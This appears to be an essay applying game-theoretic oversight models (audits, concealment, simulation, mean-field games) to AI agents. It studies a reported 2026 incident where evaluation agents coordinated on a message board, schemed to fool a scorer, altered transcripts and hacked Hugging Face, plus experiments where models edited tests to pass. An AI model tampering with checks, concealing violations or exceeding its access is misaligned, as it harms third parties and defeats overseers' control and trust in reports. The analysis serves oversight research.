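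Raising the penalty from 9 to 99 reduces the overseer's work but not the violation rate. The agent still violates in 10% of tasks, and the overseer checks only 2% of them.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a similar game between an AI that solves problems and another that audits its answers. They also charge the auditor for auditing an answer that turns out to be good. If the auditor earns $k$ for a catch, pays $a$ for each audit and pays a further $f$ for auditing good work, their equilibrium implies a violation rate of

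$$\frac{a+f}{k+f}$$

With a reward of 20, an audit cost of 1 and no cost for false alarms, the violation rate is 5%. If each false alarm costs 5, the rate rises to 24%, and removing the audit cost only lowers it to 20%. Making the record free to read therefore eliminates violations only if false alarms also cost nothing. Monitoring can also run into problems when people have to review what an AI monitor flags. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, find that a regulator's partial investment in such monitoring can cause congestion instead of deterrence.

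This balance arises because the overseer decides each time whether a check is worthwhile. An overseer who commits to a rate in advance can do better. In the first example, if a program checks a random 21% of tasks, whatever earlier checks have found, the agent can expect to lose more than it gains from any violation. The agent stops violating, and the overseer keeps running checks that find nothing. People find it hard to keep this up, but a program can do so indefinitely.

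In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study commitments of this kind, with applications such as a welfare agency that audits claims about applicants' savings. They prove that when the auditor commits in advance, a larger penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves it worse off, even if the claimants settle on the behaviour worst for the auditor. Their results also explain why the program above should check 21% of tasks instead of exactly 20%. At 20% the agent is indifferent between following the rule and breaking it, so the overseer can't count on it to comply.

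### Agents that conceal violations

The basic game treats the recognition rate as fixed, but an agent may be able to lower it. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies an agent that chooses whether to violate and how much effort to spend hiding the violation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer who checks a task recognises half of open violations but only one in twenty concealed ones, and that concealment lowers the agent's payoff by 0.3. With the original gain of 1 and penalty of 9, an open violation is worth $1-5p$ to the agent and a concealed one $0.7-0.5p$. When the overseer checks 6% of tasks, the agent violates openly and the overseer catches 3% of its violations. When the overseer checks 10%, the agent conceals its violations and the overseer catches only 0.5% of them. An overseer who judged the new policy by the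 number of violations it caught would wrongly conclude that the agent was violating less.

Even if this overseer checks everything, a concealed violation is worth 0.2 to the agent. Gans and Holden prove more generally that stronger auditing deters some agents but leads those that keep violating to conceal more. The share of their violations that the overseer catches can therefore fall as auditing increases, and the harm they cause to others can rise.

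A larger penalty can solve the problem as long as some evidence survives. In the example, the overseer could deter the agent by checking everything and raising the penalty above 13, or by checking 1% of tasks and setting a penalty of 1,400. With people, an offender's ability to pay limits the penalty. The developer of an AI agent writes its training objective and so can choose penalties on any scale. But Gans and Holden warn that a nominal penalty may not change how the agent ranks its options.

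If concealment removes all the evidence, a violation is worth 0.7 to the agent, whatever the penalty and however often the overseer checks. The developer then has to protect the evidence, make concealment harder, or reduce what the agent gains from violating. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent writes its own log by default, and nothing else records each action. Such a log could be complete and still be poor evidence, because it depends on the honesty of the agent it is supposed to check. The overseer needs other evidence, such as a record the agent doesn't write, to rule out an unrecorded violation.

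### Random checks and worthless penalties

For rare audits to deter every type of agent, Gans and Holden require two conditions besides surviving evidence. The agent must be unable to learn in advance whether the overseer will audit a particular task, and the penalty must be able to exceed the reward for that task.

Suppose an agent gains 1 from an unchecked violation and can give up 0.2 to learn whether the overseer will check its next task. It will violate only when there is no check, so its average gain is $(1-p)-0.2$, where $p$ is the probability of a check. To deter it, the overseer has to check at least 80% of tasks, and no penalty lowers that figure, because the agent never incurs it. Gans and Holden conclude that the rare but severe audits that large penalties make possible are also the most vulnerable to this kind of scouting.

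One argument for full observability is that an overseer who examines every action has no inspection schedule for the agent to discover. The agent may still be able to find out which violations the overseer fails to recognise, especially if the same monitor runs every time.

The condition about penalties matters most when there is no honest way to succeed. Suppose an agent gets 1 for appearing to complete an impossible task, 0 for giving up, and 0 if it is caught cheating. If the overseer catches nine cheating attempts in ten, an agent that cheats still gets 0.1 on average. The penalty doesn't deter cheating because an agent that is caught gets the same 0 as one that gives up honestly. A credit of 0.2 for stopping and reporting the difficulty would make honesty the better choice.

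Gans and Holden apply this to an incident in July 2026, in which agents taking part in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No OpenAI model had solved most of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, but disqualification would only have taken away credit they couldn't earn honestly. Those that believed they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose. The agents also expected a fixed check, so they had reason to try to learn how it worked.

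In this account, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' observed attempts to alter it. OpenAI had chosen the two conditions that failed, the size of the penalty and the timing of the audit decision.

### When seeing actions is worse than seeing results

So far we have assumed that the agent knows exactly what counts as a violation. But an overseer often wants an agent to use its judgement, and watching its actions can make it do so less. The economist Andrea Prat showed this in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005). He considered an expert who wants to seem able and has private information about which action is best. If the overseer watches the action, the expert may ignore this information and do whatever people expect an able expert to do.

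Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain software fault has two possible repairs. Repair A is right in 80% of cases and repair B in 20%. Able agents always know which one is right, while weak agents judge correctly only 60% of the time. Agents that follow their own judgement will choose as follows:

| | Chooses A | Chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Able agent | 80% | 20% |
| Weak agent | 56% | 44% |

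If half the agents are able, an overseer who sees only the choice should estimate a 59% chance that an agent is able if it chose A, and a 31% chance if it chose B. An able agent that wants a good rating will therefore choose A even when it knows that B is right. Once every agent always chooses A, the company gets the wrong repair in 20% of cases, and the overseer can no longer tell the able agents from the weak ones.

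An overseer who waited to see whether the repair worked before rating the agent would not create this problem, because an able agent would get its best rating by choosing the right repair. Results can arrive late or depend on luck. But if they are reasonably reliable, the overseer may do better by committing to ignore the agent's actions when rating it.

A language model has no career to protect, but something similar can happen when developers reward actions that look right to an overseer. According to Arbital, such a reward gets the agent's best effort when the overseer's estimate of an action's value is efficient relative to the agent, meaning that the agent can't predict which way the estimate will be wrong. This condition fails if the agent knows that the overseer undervalues repair B.

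Prat's overseer does worse with more information because the agent knows about the extra information and changes its behaviour. If the agent's behaviour stayed the same, more information couldn't make the overseer worse off, because he could always ignore it. This is a basic principle of decision theory. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) states it for monitoring logs, where an overseer can deliberately degrade a richer log to reproduce any policy based on a poorer one.

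### Noisy signals over many tasks

A single suspicious action may not prove much, so an overseer might wait and look for a pattern. Economists model this as a repeated game in which the overseer gets a noisy signal after each task and can later restrict the agent's access. In Liu's numerical example, there are two possible signals, and the agent can follow the protocol or deviate in one of two ways, such as cheating on a test or concealing what it has done.

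| Agent's conduct | Chance of first signal | Chance of second signal |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First deviation | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Second deviation | 11/15 | 4/15 |

The overseer reviews a block of $n$ tasks and restricts the agent if a chosen signal appears even once. Liu's formulas give the chance of this as $1-(3/5)^n$ for the first deviation and $1-(4/15)^n$ for the second. If a deviation gains the agent $g$, a restriction costs it $L$, and each task of delay reduces the weight of the penalty by a factor $\delta$, Liu states that the rule deters the first deviation when

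$$g \le \delta^n\left[1-\left(\tfrac{3}{5}\right)^n\right]L$$

and gives a matching condition for the second.

These conditions need correcting. Liu describes the rule as reacting to the second signal, but the formulas fit a rule that reacts to the first. They also leave out the chance that the rule restricts an honest agent, which is $1-(1/2)^n$ over $n$ tasks. The agent has a reason to be honest only if deviating raises its risk of restriction above that level. Over three tasks, a rule that reacts to the first signal restricts an honest agent 87.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for an agent that always uses the first deviation and 98.1% for one that always uses the second. Because the first deviation makes restriction less likely than honesty does, no penalty will deter it.

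Reacting to the second signal changes the chances to 93.6% for the first deviation and 60.6% for the second, compared with 87.5% for honesty, so the rule now rewards the second deviation instead of the first.

The same signals work much better if the overseer counts them. Suppose it reviews 100 tasks and restricts the agent unless the second signal appears between 41 and 55 times. It would restrict an honest agent about 16% of the time and an agent that always used the first deviation about 82% of the time. It would almost always restrict an agent that always used the second. The overseer still couldn't tell which tasks had gone wrong, but the agent would have a strong reason not to deviate.

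Waiting for 100 tasks weakens the penalty. If each task of delay reduces its weight by 1%, only 37% of the weight remains. A single serious violation in 100 tasks also barely changes the count, so this method is suited to persistent small violations and gives little protection against rare large ones.

### Running the agent first

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) examines how an agent's incentives change when the overseer can run a copy of the agent in advance.

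In the main example, Alice is considering letting an AI from the company Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If she hires it and it cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. But Bobble could instead have told the AI to take all $150,000. Alice has no way to check, so she expects this and walks away. Bobble then shares enough of the AI's code for her to simulate it, at a cost of $7,000, and see what it will do.

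There is now an equilibrium in which Alice usually hires the AI. Hiring it without a simulation costs her $100,000 if it steals the money, so a simulation is worth its price only if the AI would steal at least 7% of the time. Bobble gets $25,000 if the AI cooperates. If the AI steals, Bobble gets on average $150,000 multiplied by the chance that Alice doesn't simulate it. These payoffs are equal when Alice skips the simulation one time in six. In equilibrium, therefore, Bobble has the AI steal with probability 7%, and Alice simulates it five times in six. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

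If the simulation cost only $1,000, the probability of theft would fall to 1%, but Alice would still simulate five times in six. As in the inspection game, cheaper checks reduce violations without making the overseer check more often. Being able to simulate doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble's AI is so likely to steal that Alice walks away without simulating it.

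Simulating an agent means predicting it, so this arrangement still involves prediction. But much of its value comes from how the possibility of prediction changes what Bobble tells its AI to do.

Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulation reveals the AI's actual choice, but it doesn't if the AI chooses at random. If a simulation reveals only that the AI steals with probability 19%, Alice should still hire it, since she gains $1,250 on average. Bobble can exploit this by choosing a probability just low enough to keep her as a customer. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) finds that simulation that reveals only probabilities can leave the players better or worse off than simulation that reveals the choice. Such simulation fails to foster cooperation if the agent sees the overseer's move before choosing its own.

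The ability to simulate can make the overseer worse off. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' games, the agent has one action that is better for it whatever the overseer does. Without simulation, the equilibrium gives the overseer a payoff of 2 and the agent 1. If the overseer always simulates for free, the agent can choose its other action, knowing that the overseer will see this and adapt. The overseer then gets 1 and the agent gets 2. Kovařík and colleagues also show that simulation can harm both sides when cooperation depends on the agent's privacy.

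All of their results assume that the AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation, or at least can't act on the knowledge. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* examines a principal who hides whether a task is real or a test. A misaligned agent that is unsure which it faces could reveal itself during a test, and could also behave well on a real task in case it is a test.

### A crowd of agents that expects a check

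The inspection game has one agent, but about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were in contact through a shared message board during the Hugging Face incident, and 684 of them joined the attack. Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, models their decision with a mean field game, in which each agent in a large population of similar agents responds to the group's overall state.

In Graber's model, the agents already have answers to their tasks and are deciding whether to attack in order to affect the record that a scorer might inspect. An attack is worth more to an agent that thinks a check is likely and the record is within reach, and less if it expects the attack to be dangerous. No agent attacks unless its belief that the scorer checks how it got its answer is above

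$$\pi^{**} = \frac{\eta}{\eta+\psi+\varepsilon a\overline{M}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the danger the agents perceive, $\psi$ measures how far a single attacker can alter the record, and $\varepsilon a\overline{M}$ measures how far the group can alter it at its peak population, $\overline{M}$. If the first two are 1 and the third is 2, an agent will attack only if it thinks the chance of a check is above 25%. If the third rises to 6, for example because the group is larger, the threshold falls to 12.5%.

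An agent that expects a check is less likely to break the rules in the inspection game but more likely to attack in Graber's model, because the agents in that model have already broken the rules and can hope to affect the evidence. If agents cannot alter the record, alone or as a group, the formula gives a threshold of 1, so even an agent that is almost certain of a check has no reason to attack. This agrees with Gans and Holden's condition that evidence must survive concealment.

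Most of the agents on the board joined the attack within a day. Graber argues that they were reacting to public discoveries, each of which lowered the level of belief at which an attack was worthwhile, rather than copying one another. In the basic version of the model, additional attackers make waiting more attractive, because a method that everyone can use then arrives sooner.

Graber states most of the model's important limits. The model describes the several hundred agents that responded to the discoveries but not the dozen or so that made them, so it can't explain when the discoveries happened. The first version didn't fit the record, and Graber added features to correct each failure, so the final fit isn't an independent test. The published record also doesn't show which agents had received assignments from the coordinators, so Graber couldn't check whether those agents attacked earlier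 or more often than the others. A single incident can show that this kind of model is feasible, but not that it would predict the next incident.

### Whether AI agents respond to the threat of review

All of these models assume that an agent changes its behaviour when a violation becomes less attractive. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested a similar assumption by applying theories from criminology to AI agents, including the theory that a capable guardian discourages crime.

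They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that a task would be accepted only if all the tests passed. No program that followed the specification could pass all five. An agent counted as cheating if it edited the test file or wrote a program that passed the faulty test.

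In 600 runs, five models attempted every task under three levels of pressure, with and without a note that a human auditor would review every change to the files. Ozer and Nti had registered their predictions beforehand. They later ran two more models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3. They then gave all seven a different instruction, which was to follow the specification over any test that contradicted it, leave that test failing, and report the conflict.

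| Model | Cheated without auditor note | Cheated with auditor note | Cheated with stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Across the five registered models, the note reduced the odds of cheating by an estimated 40%, with an uncertainty range from a 65% reduction to a 2% increase. The result was not statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses ($p = 0.093$). Among those five, only GPT-5.6 Sol clearly responded to the threat of review. Kimi K3 responded more strongly, but the comparisons between individual models were exploratory.

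The stated rule worked much better. None of the models cheated in 280 runs, whereas the five that had cheated before did so in 88% of the matching runs without the rule. This part of the experiment was not registered. The instruction also told the agents that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome, so they no longer had to choose between cheating and failing. This resembles the credit for stopping that Gans and Holden recommend, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the rule.

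DeepSeek and Qwen responded weakly to the auditor note, but they did not necessarily ignore it. When DeepSeek cheated, it considered the possibility of detection 53% of the time with the note and 18% without it. For Qwen, the figures were 62% and 17%. An agent has no reason to fear a review if it expects the auditor to approve of its action, and in one run Qwen edited a faulty test after reasoning that a human auditor would understand why the change was necessary.

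Ozer and Nti also didn't mention a penalty in the note, so in terms of the inspection game, they raised only the probability of a check. Their experiment shows that announcing a review is an unreliable way to stop cheating, but not how these models would respond to a real penalty. They tested only seven models on small, artificial tasks, and agents doing longer work might behave differently.

A model's statements about deterrence are a poor guide to whether it can be deterred. In an earlier part of the study, Ozer and Nti asked the models to imagine having human impulses and to choose between honest options and shortcuts. DeepSeek and Qwen often gave the risk of getting caught as their main reason for refusing a shortcut, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did and usually gave moral reasons. Yet of the three, only GPT-5.6 Sol cheated less when it expected an auditor.

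Penalties can also work through training, without the agent having to think about them. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely. They trained one model to solve programming problems and another to check its code, and adjusted the rewards for both during training. This reduced hallucinations (confident but wrong solutions) by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. On a separate programming benchmark, it reduced them by 32% compared with training with a fixed reward.

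When Agarwal and colleagues trained the solver without an auditor, it came to decline almost every problem. A model can avoid mistakes by attempting nothing, so a developer who penalises errors also has to reward useful work. Training can only penalise the errors that the auditor recognises. If the solver learns to make mistakes that look right, the auditor will recognise fewer of them, and the developer can see every answer but still fail to deter the wrong ones.

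## Can motives be read from a complete record? The 2026 incidents

Gans and Holden's explanation of the Hugging Face attack and Graber's mean-field model both depend on what the agents wanted and what they believed about the scoring of their tasks. Most of what outsiders know about these motives and beliefs comes from three investigators whom OpenAI allowed to examine the record. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises and free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, but did not pay them.

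Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, drew on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought. They also had a copy of the message board where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. AI agents did most of the reading. The researchers estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board between July 7 and July 13.

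The record gave close to full observability and also included the agents' written reasoning, so if motives can be read from a record at all, it should have been possible with this one.

### Tasks with no honest solution

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The instructions ruled out any other method. But in many exercises the flaw doesn't lead to the flag, so there is no honest way to succeed. The benchmark's developers think this is true of 30–40% of the exercises. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counts 198 out of 898 that no model has solved.

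OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without using the flaw. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the program that grades their work, would read each transcript and disqualify any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. An agent that had already seen its generated flag described itself as "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to detect this. Hundreds of agents therefore joined projects to fool the scorer.

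On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent took internal data from Hugging Face's servers. By the afternoon, hundreds of other agents had joined in.

### Answers or the scorer

Two August 26 reports on the incident disagree about why the agents did this. OpenAI says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and that they thought Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

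The main evidence is an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI model read each transcript and listed every reason for joining that it could find.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
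| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two reasons. The AI model also picked a main motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these judgements closely. They suspect that many agents in the smaller group wanted the records for something other than a solution, such as how the scorer had treated an earlier attempt.

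So OpenAI's explanation describes something most of the agents wanted, but it probably wasn't the main goal for most of them. Cotra had made the same mistake when she went into the investigation assuming that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answer keys. She had also imagined a few agents breaking out separately, or several launched by a single agent. When she read reports of agents leaving notes for each other, she pictured something much more limited than a message board with 1,200 users. She didn't expect agents to risk their own tasks for one another, or to go to such lengths to tamper with their own records.

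Cotra formed these expectations from OpenAI's first public statement and some press reports, so her mistakes are not evidence about what an overseer with a full record could have known. OpenAI's account is better evidence because the company had the record and drew on the independent investigation in its analysis. Its report still gives the simpler motive.

### Where the two motives lead to different actions

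Both motives led the agents to break into the same company, but they lead to different choices in several situations. An overseer trying to predict what the agents would do next would therefore have needed to know which motive was stronger.

| Situation | An agent that wants solutions | An agent that wants to understand the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| It is sure that its task is impossible | Has no reason to attack | Still has a reason to attack |
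| It finds a worked solution to its task | Takes the solution and leaves | Keeps looking for how attempts were graded |
| Hugging Face has nothing about the scorer | Carries on searching | Loses interest and looks elsewhere |

The first row provides the best evidence. Many of the agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, and the board had a method for generating any flag they needed. If an agent was right that its task was impossible, a worked solution would have been no use to it. It is hard to explain why such agents joined if they mainly wanted solutions.

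The second row would be a good test, but we can't tell an agent's motive just from the fact that it took data. For example, agents downloaded a private file from CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many of its tasks with ExploitGym. The file would have interested an agent with either motive.

The third row also seems to support the scorer explanation at first. An agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents were supposed to attack. It sent others to check, but they found no connection, and it seemed to lose interest. Attacks on Hugging Face then fell sharply on July 12, which Wijk and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of useful information about the scorer. By July 13 the remaining agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's systems.

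But at about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including every main coordinator of the attack. The investigators think an outside process ended their runs. On July 13, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Activity would therefore have fallen whatever the agents wanted, and those still running had few other targets. The coordinator's transcript also ends soon after it seemed to lose interest, so it may have used up its budget.

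Some agents had no definite plan. The agent that first managed to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find earlier agents' hidden logs for its task, reasoning that "even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration". Wijk and colleagues found that agents often couldn't say how the attack would help them and were acting on a broad hope of finding something interesting. There may be no fact about whether such an agent wants solutions or the scorer. An overseer could more usefully predict that it will keep exploring whatever it can reach.

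### A check that did not exist

The agents broke into another company to learn about a scorer that they wrongly believed read transcripts. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the flag it had generated.

This is a real case of the problem Bellot and colleagues described with their medical AI, where the overseer knows the AI's goal but not its beliefs. Suppose an overseer at OpenAI had known that the agents wanted to pass, that they could generate the flags, and exactly how the scoring worked. The overseer would naturally have predicted that the agents would submit their flags and finish. That prediction would have been badly wrong, even though everything the overseer knew was true.

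Bellot and colleagues' grounding assumption is that the AI is right about the consequences of each of its decisions. That assumption fails here. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so the agent never found out whether the answer had passed. Its beliefs about the scorer came from a research paper.

In another respect, the overseer of these agents was much better off than the overseer of the medical AI, because the agents wrote down their beliefs. A system that only chooses between two treatments leaves no record of what it expects a new drug to do. On the morning of July 9, two days before the attack, one agent told another on the message board that the scorer was strict about how agents obtained their flags. By July 10, most of the messages were about ways to get around this. Posting a message is an action, so an overseer could have discovered the belief without reading any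 agent's chain of thought.

An overseer who had found the motive could have acted on it. Announcing that nobody was checking transcripts would probably have removed the main reason for the attack, although it would also have let every agent pass by cheating. The announcement would have been less useful with agents that mainly wanted worked solutions, so the overseer had a practical reason to get the motive right.

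The agents wrote so much down because they were working together. A single agent with the same mistaken belief would have had nobody to tell, and its actions alone might have looked like an ordinary search for answers.

### Why the agents helped one another

The investigators found many agents helping others at no clear benefit to themselves. Agents shared discoveries freely and passed on their notes when their own runs were about to end. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances of completing their own tasks. At least three explanations fit this behaviour:

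- The agents cared about the success of other agents.
- They thought they had already lost, so helping cost them nothing.
- They treated requests on the board as instructions.

If an agent helps because it cares about the others, it should sometimes help even when it has a good chance of passing its own task. If it helps because it thinks it has lost, it should help only when it expects to fail. If it helps because it follows instructions, it should help whoever gives it an assignment.

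The transcripts contain statements that support each explanation. One agent hesitated to give up its very large remaining budget for an experiment, then agreed after others pressed it, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another decided it should obey the collective. A third called a similar experiment altruistic because it would never see the result. Wijk and colleagues also report that, according to one researcher, OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but they did not investigate whether this training explained the behaviour.

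The agents' actions when helping others put their own tasks at risk are more informative than what they wrote. Most of the agents that took serious risks in the investigators' detailed examples either believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway or had little of their budget left. Recruiters on the board deliberately looked for such agents. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment called off its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed what the others might learn.

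This pattern fits agents that are generous when they have little to lose. It doesn't show that they would give up a task they expected to pass. An overseer who read only the reasoning might easily predict more self-sacrifice than would occur.

### Rules the agents knew they were breaking

The record is clear enough to reject the explanation that the agents hacked Hugging Face because they mistakenly thought it was part of their task. The investigators searched a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged that what they were doing was out of bounds. They found no agent that concluded the hack was an intended part of the task.

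This knowledge made little difference to what the agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. One agent noted that the attack went beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

There were a few exceptions:

- One agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it.
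- Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.
- A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for permission, another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was going on, and none of those agents did. Some decided it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to report it and did not look for one.

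An overseer who read the agents' doubts about the attack and expected them to stop would have been wrong nearly every time. The agents did hold back from some actions, but a handful of cases is too few to tell which actions they would reliably have refused.

In Ozer and Nti's experiment, none of the seven models cheated once they had been told to follow the specification and report any conflict. ExploitGym's instructions also stated a rule and warned that breaking it would mean failing the task, but there the rule failed. The most obvious difference is that Ozer and Nti's agents could succeed by reporting the problem, whereas an agent with an impossible ExploitGym task could pass only by cheating. The research model's training in persistence may also have mattered.

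OpenAI later built a test of how often models compromise infrastructure outside the scope of ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the original when the agents ran with the software and standing instructions that its customers' agents get. Those instructions encourage an agent to stay within bounds. Because OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, the result doesn't show which was responsible. But an overseer can still use it to forecast the rate under different conditions without first working out what the agents wanted.

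### Goals or habits

In all of these explanations, the agents are pursuing a goal. OpenAI also reviewed the research model's training and found evidence that some of the behaviour was a habit that training had rewarded.

In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent took more control of the system than it was supposed to have, changed the time, and earned a reward. In another task, an agent asked to recreate a piece of software got access to the original, copied it, and earned a reward too. Such cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more common as training went on. OpenAI also believes that the model's use of improvised message boards came from training with an official tool for working with other agents.

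An agent that turns to a message board out of habit should do so whether or not it needs help. An agent that is trying to pass its task should do so mostly when it is stuck. OpenAI's figures favour the second explanation. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up only 22% of the benchmark, but they accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

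$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

That figure probably exaggerates the effect of being stuck. An agent with a solvable task may finish quickly, while one with an impossible task keeps going and has more time to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part in the board when allowed to reason for longer. Even a habit unrelated to difficulty would therefore appear more often in the hard tasks.

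The two explanations can both be true, since training could have taught the model to try forbidden routes when the permitted ones fail. But they call for different responses from a developer. Removing impossible tasks would help if agents misbehave only when they are stuck, but a model that has learned to probe its surroundings whatever the task would keep doing so even if every task were solvable.

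### What the investigators could not test

The best way to separate motives would have been to run the agents again under different conditions. Investigators could, for example, have told half of them that the scorer didn't read transcripts and counted how many still attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so neither Wijk and colleagues nor OpenAI's researchers could use it. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it left the investigators, like an overseer without access to the weights, with only a log to study. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but it accounted for only about one in twenty of the agents involved.

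The investigation's agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how training had produced their behaviour. An overseer would most want these questions answered before using a similar model. A record of one week's behaviour in one set of tasks can't answer them without further experiments. An agent attacked Hugging Face because it was trying to understand a scorer, but an overseer can't tell from this what it would do if the information were somewhere more dangerous to attack.

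The investigators' account also changed as they got more of the record. At the end of their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Those turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. A larger set, which OpenAI selected by a simple search for contact with the message board, led them to expand and revise the report substantially. Until then, for instance, they had mistaken part of an agent's name, which often appeared in messages, for the name of a phase in one of the agents' projects.

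Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations the investigators found were all small and obvious tests, but an overseer still can't assume that even a nearly complete log is accurate. The two reports differ on this point too, as OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

None of this seriously weakens the finding about the scorer, because that finding rests on what hundreds of agents wrote to each other over several days, and they had little reason to mislead one another about the scorer. These problems matter more for claims that something didn't happen. For example, Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about deceiving humans, but they say their searches could have missed clearer cases, especially if there were only a few.

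### Warning signs before the attack

In August, people could explain the attack much better than anyone had predicted it in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's report gives enough dates to work out which signs someone could have seen in time.

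| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training began leaving each other notes asking for files they needed | No response reported |
| May 26 | Agents got unauthorised access to the internet | An internal team saw some of this at around the time |
| June 26 | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to an internal server | Responders found it on July 5 |
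| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy use by agents put the same server out of action | OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | Security tests resumed | OpenAI had fixed the weakness it had found |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and set up new message boards | No alert led to a response until July 19 |

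The most useful sign came on June 27, two weeks before the attack. Staff at OpenAI knew by then that agents in this evaluation were communicating on a message board and using an internal server to reach other parts of the network. Even without knowing why, anyone who expected similar agents to do the same when the tests resumed would have been right within a day.

OpenAI fixed the specific weakness the agents had used, but the record already suggested that they hadn't found it by chance and would look for another. Agents in several separate runs had kept looking for outside access when they couldn't do their tasks without it. OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not, at the time, appreciate that the message board existed or why it mattered. So some people in the company had the information, but it hadn't reached everyone who needed it.

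Which company the agents would attack was harder to predict, but there were warning signs. In May, agents in training had twice used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials, once while looking for a missing file. OpenAI found no evidence linking the later of these episodes to the July attack, but an overseer who knew about them would have had no reason to rule out this kind of action. A much more specific sign came on the morning of July 9, when the agent that had started the main message board asked there for Hugging Face credentials because it wanted to see a restricted dataset. The credentials appeared on the board about a day later, and the first successful theft of internal data came 19 hours after that.

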